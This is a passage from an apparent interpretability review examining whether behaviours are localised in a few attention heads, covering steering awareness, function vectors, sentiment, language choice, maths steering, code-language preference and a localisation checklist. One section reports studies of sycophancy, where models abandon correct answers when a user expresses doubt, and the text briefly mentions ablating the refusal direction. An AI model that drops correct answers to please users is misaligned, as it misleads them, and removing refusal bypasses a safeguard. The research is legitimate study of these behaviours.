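Even if a set of heads restores the whole coordinate and steering stays within the natural range, it may still take many later components to carry the effect. The number of components that write to a direction can differ from the number that read from it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found the opposite case for sycophancy, where they needed a broad circuit to rebuild the direction's coordinate but only a compact one to carry its effect to the output.

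Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, describe a case in which the components that read a steering vector are spread out. They fine-tuned seven chat models to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations and, if so, which concept it represented. In Gemma 2 9B, they added the vectors at layer 28 of 42, at the last token of the prompt. The model detected 90.8% of the vectors for concepts it had not seen in training, and it never reported a vector when there was none.

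To find the heads responsible, they ablated the top five heads in each layer after the injection, one layer at a time. The detection rate changed by less than 3% for every layer. They suggest self-repair as one reason. This test doesn't rule out a circuit spread over several layers, because they don't report ablating the top heads of all thirteen later layers together.

They then froze the attention outputs in a growing range of layers, replacing them with the values from a run without the vector. The table gives the detection score for three of the concepts.

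| Layers with frozen attention | Anger | Fear | Love |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.723 | 0.498 | 0.520 |
| 29–30 | 0.535 | 0.535 | 0.387 |
| 29–34 | 0.512 | 0.461 | 0.365 |
| 29–37 | 0.482 | 0.434 | 0.332 |
| 29–41 | 0.393 | 0.393 | 0.332 |
| None, and no vector added | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.348 |

For anger, freezing the first two layers removed half of the difference from the clean run, and freezing each further group removed a little more. For love, freezing the first two layers removed most of the difference, and freezing a few more removed the rest. For fear, freezing the first two layers raised the score slightly, and part of the effect remained even when all thirteen were frozen. Three concepts are too few to say which pattern is typical. The researchers also let attention in layers 29 and 30 respond normally while blocking the added vector from travelling further. Detection fell to its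 level without a vector, so those two layers can't produce detection by themselves.

The activations changed just as gradually. Fonseca Rivera and Africa defined a detection direction as the average change that the added vectors caused at layer 41. At layer 28, the change caused by a new concept had a cosine similarity of about 0.2 to this direction. The similarity rose steadily to about 0.75 at layer 41, with no jump that would point to a single layer. They also fitted one linear map, plus a constant, to predict the change at layer 41 from the original vector. Adding the predicted change at layer 41 gave a detection probability of 0.503, against 0.502 for the full steered run. Adding the original vector there gave only 0.326.

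A single direction that is easy to steer therefore controls detection, even though many layers work together to produce it. A researcher could find this direction by starting from layer 41, but would find no heads worth removing if they started from the heads. Because fine-tuning created this ability, it may not resemble behaviours learned in ordinary training.

We can distinguish spread-out readers from missing writers by setting the coordinate to its natural value by hand, which makes the writers irrelevant, and then blocking the later components from responding. If blocking any small group barely changes the behaviour but blocking all of them removes it, the effect is spread among the readers. Each group needs to span several layers, because the other layers can compensate when only one is blocked.

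## When a few components are enough, and how the measurement decides

Sometimes a few attention heads do seem to carry a direction. To show that they write it, a researcher has to measure what they do in unedited runs. Successful steering supports the weaker claim that they are a good place to steer, and several of the best-known cases support only that claim.

### Function vectors

A language model given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:" will usually continue with "slow". Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from examples in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that a small set of attention heads carries information about the task to the token where the model answers.

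For each task, they averaged every head's output at the last token of prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated a task, and replaced one head's output with its stored average. A head's score is how much this raises the probability of the right answer, averaged over prompts and tasks. Finally, they added up the stored averages of the highest-scoring heads:

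$$v_t = \sum_{h \in S} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

Here $\bar{a}_h^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $h$ on task $t$, $S$ is the chosen set of heads, and $v_t$ is the function vector for the task. $S$ had 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, and 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B, about 2% in each case.

Todd and colleagues added the function vector about a third of the way through the network, at the last token of prompts that contained no examples. GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. They tested only questions that the model answers correctly when it sees ten examples, so the vector recovers more than half of the accuracy that the examples give. Adding the average of the entire residual stream at one layer instead raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5%. That comparison slightly favours the function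 vector, because the stream's average also contains whatever all kinds of prompts have in common.

The chosen heads write the function vector by definition, since it is the sum of their outputs. The experiment shows that this sum is enough to start the task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether models also rely on such heads when they have real examples. In 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, they scored the heads as Todd and colleagues had and mean-ablated the top 1 to 20%. On tasks not used in the scoring, accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of random heads. For simple word tasks, this evidence comes close to showing that in-context learning is localised, but it doesn't include a run in which only these heads work normally.

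Earlier researchers had attributed in-context learning to induction heads, which continue repeated text. Yin and Steinhardt traced most of their disagreement with this work to the choice of measure. The earlier work compared how well a model predicts the 500th and the 50th token of a text. Removing induction heads affected that measure more than removing function-vector heads did in models with more than 345 million parameters. Function-vector heads mattered more for accuracy on tasks with examples, except in the smallest model, where the two kinds mattered about equally.

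A good function vector doesn't identify a unique set of heads either. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) selects heads without patching. It predicts each head's output from its average attention between pairs of words, then picks the heads whose actual outputs differ most from the prediction. The resulting vectors transferred tasks about as well as those from the original method.

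#### Heads that work against the task

Not all heads that respond to a task help with it. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models four pairs of numbers labelled A or B by a hidden rule, and a fifth pair to label. Wang looked for heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the example labels, then tested each one by intervention. Summed over the six combinations of model and rule family, 54 heads supported the right label and 27 suppressed it.

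In the smallest model, on one of the rule families, zeroing the supporting heads lowered the correct label's lead by 0.25 nats, and zeroing the opposing heads raised it by 0.29. Zeroing both groups together changed it by 0.00, so a researcher who ran only that test would have concluded that these heads do nothing.

The method of removal also affects the result. When Wang replaced both groups with their average outputs instead of zeros, the lead fell by 0.17. The difference between methods is much larger in the one-billion-parameter model on the other rule family. Zeroing the supporting heads cut its accuracy from 54.6% to 31.2%, while replacing their outputs with averages raised it to 63.4%. None of the models did these tasks well before the interventions, so the accuracies are weak evidence. The heads also changed roles between tasks. One group suppressed right answers on the number rules,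 but zeroing it on antonyms lowered the right answer's score by 1.56, so it had been helping there.

The method may not work in every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors were effective mainly at the colon before an answer, and that they did not get Gemma 3 models to perform a task without examples.

### Heads that carry sentiment

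*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest case of heads writing along a direction. The paper fits a direction for positive and negative sentiment in GPT-2 Small with each of five methods, including the difference in means. At the first layer, the cosine similarities between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99.

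Tigges and colleagues then studied prompts of the form "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", which the model should complete with a word such as "great". By patching paths between heads and examining attention patterns, they found a circuit of nine heads. Two heads in layer 7 read the sentiment of the adjective and the verb and write it at the last occurrence of "movie". Later heads read the adjective, the verb and "movie", and write the result at the final token. They call the middle step summarisation, because the model stores the sentiment at a word that has none of its own.

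The heads in this circuit copy sentiment information to later tokens rather than create it. The direction already separates positive from negative words at the first layer, so at the adjective most of the coordinate must come from the embedding and the earliest components. Whether a few heads write the sentiment direction therefore depends on the token where the researcher splits the coordinate.

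The tests on natural text examined the direction, not the nine heads. Tigges and colleagues used the larger Pythia-1.4b for a test on real film reviews. Ablating the direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy, and ablating it only at commas removed 36%. Swapping the coordinate along the difference-in-means direction between positive and negative prompts moved the answer by 73.9% of the full difference on the template, but by only 27.5% on the reviews.

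### Heads that are a good place to steer

To find the heads that write a given direction, Su and colleagues measured how closely each head's output points along it. For French, they took the direction from a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma-2-2B-it and averaged the cosine similarity between each head's output and that direction over about 100 texts that strongly activated the feature. Five of the 208 heads stood out, all in the later layers. Multiplying their outputs by −1 cut the share of French replies to 3,188 French questions from 85.35% to 1.66%. Steering with the feature itself lowered the share to 3.98% at best. This fits Liu and colleagues' suspicion that attention carries the choice of language.

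The five heads do write along the French direction, but these results don't establish how much of the coordinate they supply. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a head that writes a tiny vector in exactly the right direction outranks one that writes a large vector at an angle. And reversing a head is a stronger intervention than removing it. If a set of heads writes $s$ units out of a total of $T$, then

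$$z_{\text{removed}} = T - s, \qquad z_{\text{reversed}} = T - 2s$$

In the 10-unit example, the top three heads together write 3 units, so removing their contribution leaves 7 and reversing it leaves 4. With a threshold of 6, only the reversal stops the behaviour.

#### Eight heads for mathematics

Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, steered a few heads to make models work through mathematics problems that they would otherwise answer directly. They asked a model for direct answers and marked them right or wrong. For each head $h$, they computed the difference-in-means direction $\theta_h$ between right and wrong answers at the last prompt token, and the standard deviation $\sigma_h$ of the head's activations along that direction. Steering adds $\alpha\sigma_h\theta_h$ to the head's activation, so $\alpha$ is the steering strength in standard deviations.

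Every head has such a direction, so the researchers needed a rule for choosing heads. They compared how often each token opened a right answer and a wrong one, and called the difference $\Delta p$. Right answers mostly began with "To", as in "To find the total". A head's score is

$$s_h = \left(W_U^{\top}\Delta p\right)\cdot\left(W_O^h\,\sigma_h\theta_h\right)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $W_O^h$ is the head's output matrix. The score is high if steering the head directly promotes the tokens that open right answers.

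In Llama-3.1-8B, steering the best eight heads raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 65.0% to 83.7%. Steering four heads gave 81.9%, two gave 80.4%, and one gave 75.1%, so a single head produced more than half of the gain. Reversing the direction cut accuracy to 46.8%. Dutta and colleagues tested random heads on a harder benchmark, where steering the selected heads gained only 4.2 points. Steering eight random heads from the same layers gained 0.3 points, and steering the selected heads along a random direction lowered accuracy slightly.

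These controls show that the choice of head and direction matters for steering. They are no evidence that the eight heads produce good reasoning in the unedited model, because the researchers chose the heads by their predicted effect on the first token and never removed them. The steering strengths are also far outside the normal range, since the search covered values of $\alpha$ from 8 to 32 and a head would almost never move even 8 standard deviations by itself. In the comparison of layers, steering Llama worked best at its last layer. Sinii and colleagues had found that a steering vector at the last layer of another model worked mainly by making the answer begin with "To". Much of the gain may therefore come from the opening word, which commits the model to explaining its answer.

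#### Sycophancy at the heads

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied a narrower kind of sycophancy than excessive praise, in which a model answers a factual question correctly, the user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong answer. They trained linear probes to detect this from head outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and steered along the probes' directions. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers that the model abandoned.

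| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Heads, probe direction | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| MLPs, probe direction | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Steering at the heads worked best in both models, and its effect grew more smoothly as the steering strength increased. But the residual stream contained information about sycophancy just as clearly, since a probe there reached 99.6% accuracy in Gemma. So steering at the heads doesn't work better because sycophancy is present only there.

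Nor can it lie in the heads as a location. If steering adds $\delta_h$ to each head of one layer before the output matrix, the layer writes

$$\sum_h W_O^h(a_h + \delta_h) = \sum_h W_O^h a_h + \sum_h W_O^h\delta_h$$

where $a_h$ is the head's own result before that matrix. In a model like Llama, which doesn't normalise the outputs of its components, adding the last sum to the residual stream after attention would have exactly the same effect. The heads' advantage must come from better vectors, or from steering several layers at once. The comparison also gave the heads more chances, because Genadi and colleagues searched over both the number of heads and the strength.

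When Dutta and colleagues steered the heads whose probes best separated right from wrong answers in mathematics, Llama's accuracy on the harder benchmark fell from 40.8% to 23.6%. Probe accuracy is a reasonable way to choose candidate heads, but only a test shows whether steering them works.

Genadi and colleagues also found that the 32 heads with the best probes attended more to the user's doubt and the model's apology than the 32 with the worst, so the doubt could plausibly reach the answer through those heads. To show that they make the model switch its answer, the researchers would have had to remove them and check whether the model keeps its first answer.

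### One behaviour in 55 settings

Studies of different behaviours rarely use the same method, so it is hard to tell whether their conclusions differ because of the models or the measurements. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (Kumar, Maity and colleagues, 2026) varies the measurement while studying a single behaviour, the tendency of code models to write Python. It covers five base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with Rust, C# and PHP as the alternatives to Python.

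Their main prompts contain a short function under a comment that names its language, then repeat the comment, so the model has to start a function in that language. The score is the probability of tokens that start code in the other language minus the probability of tokens that start Python code, and ranges from −1 to 1. In the base models, the score averaged about 1.6 higher on prompts tagged with the other language than on prompts tagged Python.

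To find a circuit, Kumar and colleagues first mean-ablate each head and MLP on the prompt in the other language and keep the ones whose removal lowers the score most, up to a fixed budget. They then patch these components into the Python prompt, strongest first, until the set achieves 90% of the effect of patching all the candidates. Finally, they compare this set's effect with that of 30 random sets of the same size and correct for the number of tests.

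| Models and prompts | Budget | Circuit beats random sets | Steering switches the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, tagged prompts | 12 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Base models, tagged prompts | 40 | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Instruction-tuned models, tagged prompts | 12 | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Base models, naturally occurring code | 12 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

An earlier version of the study used only the first row's setup and concluded that the preference was not localised and that steering never worked. Raising the budget from 12 to 40 changed both conclusions. The best example is PHP in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, where the circuit moved the score by −0.01 with a budget of 12, but three MLPs and one head moved it by 1.25 with a budget of 40. Some of these four components must have ranked below twelfth when the researchers removed components one at a time, much like the redundant heads in the previous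 section.

#### Significance and size

Beating random sets is only one of the three tests for a localised behaviour, and most of these circuits do badly on another, faithfulness. Of the six circuits that beat random sets at a budget of 40, four moved the score by less than 0.07, or under 5% of the gap, and the other two reproduced about 41% and 71% of it. So the preference is localised in six of 15 settings if a circuit only has to beat random sets, in two if it must also reproduce a third of the gap, and in none at the usual threshold of 85%. A very small effect can be significant if it is consistent across prompts, and here the 64 pairs of prompts came from only four templates.

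A significant effect can be in the wrong direction. In three settings, patching in components from a prompt in the other language made the model more confident about Python, and the effect differed significantly from that of random sets. Each time, the search had found no small subset, so it returned every candidate. Kumar and colleagues show that patching late layers into a different context pushes the model towards Python whatever the source language, so patching in every candidate also causes this disruption. They treat such results as failed searches, not as circuits that oppose the target.

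#### Different prompts

On pairs of real programs, the gap between the two languages fell from about 1.6 to about 0.01. Those prompts end where the paired programs end, and the next token there is hardly ever the start of a function. No circuit beat random sets, but there was almost no gap for a circuit to explain. The researchers forced the choice of language in the tagged prompts, and the natural prompts mostly test positions where the model isn't making that choice, so neither score measures how often a model will write Python when asked for something else.

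Steering switched the next token in nine of the 45 settings with tagged prompts. Steering by the natural difference between the two languages was enough in three of the nine, including the only two settings where patching also raised the score above zero. The other six needed at least twice that difference, and strong steering often made the text repetitive. This fits the earlier explanation that a set of components can't reproduce a steering effect that needs a larger push than those components ever supply.

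### The choice of unit

Heads and MLPs are convenient units because the architecture defines them, but a computation doesn't have to follow their boundaries. As the 10-unit example showed, the effective number of writers also changes with how finely a researcher divides the model. Two findings about refusal seem contradictory partly because they use different units. Siu and colleagues needed 28 to 48% of the attention layers and MLPs, while Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu rebuilt the coordinate with 0.27% of the edges.

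Splitting components into finer units sometimes shows that a few of those units account for much of a behaviour. Ahmad and colleagues traced more than half of a model's judgement of truth to one or two neurons, and Palit and colleagues found two sparse features that contributed much of a toxicity score.

#### Pieces that cross heads

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) split the 24 weight matrices in the four layers of a small model into 38,912 pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads one direction and writes one direction, and the subcomponents of a matrix add up approximately to that matrix. Training made the model rely on as few subcomponents as possible for each input, and required that it still work when an adversary switched the unneeded ones partly on or off. About 10,000 subcomponents ended up in use, with an average of 205 at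 each token.

A subcomponent of an attention matrix can cover all the heads in its layer, because the heads' matrices are joined into one. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much of each query and key subcomponent lay in each head, and found none confined to a single head. They call this only suggestive, since weights in a head don't prove that the head uses them.

They therefore tested one behaviour, attending to the previous token. One of the second layer's six heads puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Most of the other heads in the layer do the same to a lesser degree, though researchers would normally call only the first one the previous-token head. Ablating a single query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had been attending there, while ablating any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. The behaviour is spread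 over most of the layer's heads, but it comes from one query subcomponent that interacts with one key subcomponent.

This doesn't show that subcomponents are the correct unit. When only the subcomponents judged important for each input were switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training compute. The model is also tiny compared with the chat models in which researchers study refusal.

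#### When the unit decides the answer in advance

A researcher can make any behaviour that depends on one direction look compact by defining the unit after finding the direction. For example, we could count everything that any component writes along the refusal direction as one unit. Removing this unit is directional ablation, so it would pass the removal test, but this would only repeat the finding that the direction controls refusal. A count of units is informative only if the units come from the architecture or from a decomposition made without this behaviour in mind.

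Learned units raise a further problem because their number can depend on the tool. When Bushnaq and colleagues enlarged their transcoder dictionaries from about 4,000 to about 32,000 features, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion. A larger dictionary tends to split one broad feature into several narrow ones, so a circuit of five features in one dictionary might have twenty in another. By contrast, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers increased the available number eightfold.

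### A checklist for a localisation claim

To say that a few components produce a behaviour, a researcher should report seven things.

1. The unit. State whether the components are layers, heads, neurons, features or subcomponents, and how many the model has in total. For learned units, say how large the dictionary was and whether it was trained before anyone chose the behaviour.

2. The budget. Give the number of components that the search was allowed to keep, as a count and as a share of the total. Kumar and colleagues recommend repeating the search at several budgets and reporting a curve, in the way that other studies report several random seeds.

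3. The contrast set. Name the two kinds of run whose difference the circuit is supposed to explain, including any edit to the activations. Repeat the test on prompts that look more like ordinary use, and check first that the behaviour still occurs there.

4. The target. A circuit can explain a coordinate at one layer and token, the score of the next token, or the content of whole replies. Evidence about one of these doesn't carry over to the others. If the target is the effect of steering, give the steering strength as a multiple of the natural gap.

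5. A keep test and a remove test. Run both on the whole set together and on new prompts. Report what replaced the missing outputs, since zeros and averages can give opposite results. If some members oppose the behaviour, test the supporting and opposing members separately as well.

6. Random sets of equal size. They should match the circuit in the type of component and, if possible, in layer. In CodeLlama-7B, heads outnumber MLPs by 32 to 1, so four components drawn at random will include no MLP almost nine times out of ten. A circuit of MLPs might beat such sets simply because an MLP usually does more than a head.

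7. The share of the direction. Split the coordinate exactly, and report how much of it the set writes, with positive and negative contributions apart. This figure distinguishes heads that write the direction from heads that are only a good place to steer.

These details make a claim longer but much easier to judge. For the PHP circuit in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a writer would report that a search among heads and MLPs with a budget of 40, on 64 pairs of tagged prompts, found four components that reproduce 71% of the difference in the next token's score when patched into a Python prompt, while random sets of the same size reproduce less than 2%. The writer would add that the researchers removed components only one at a time and didn't measure how much of the steering direction the four components write.
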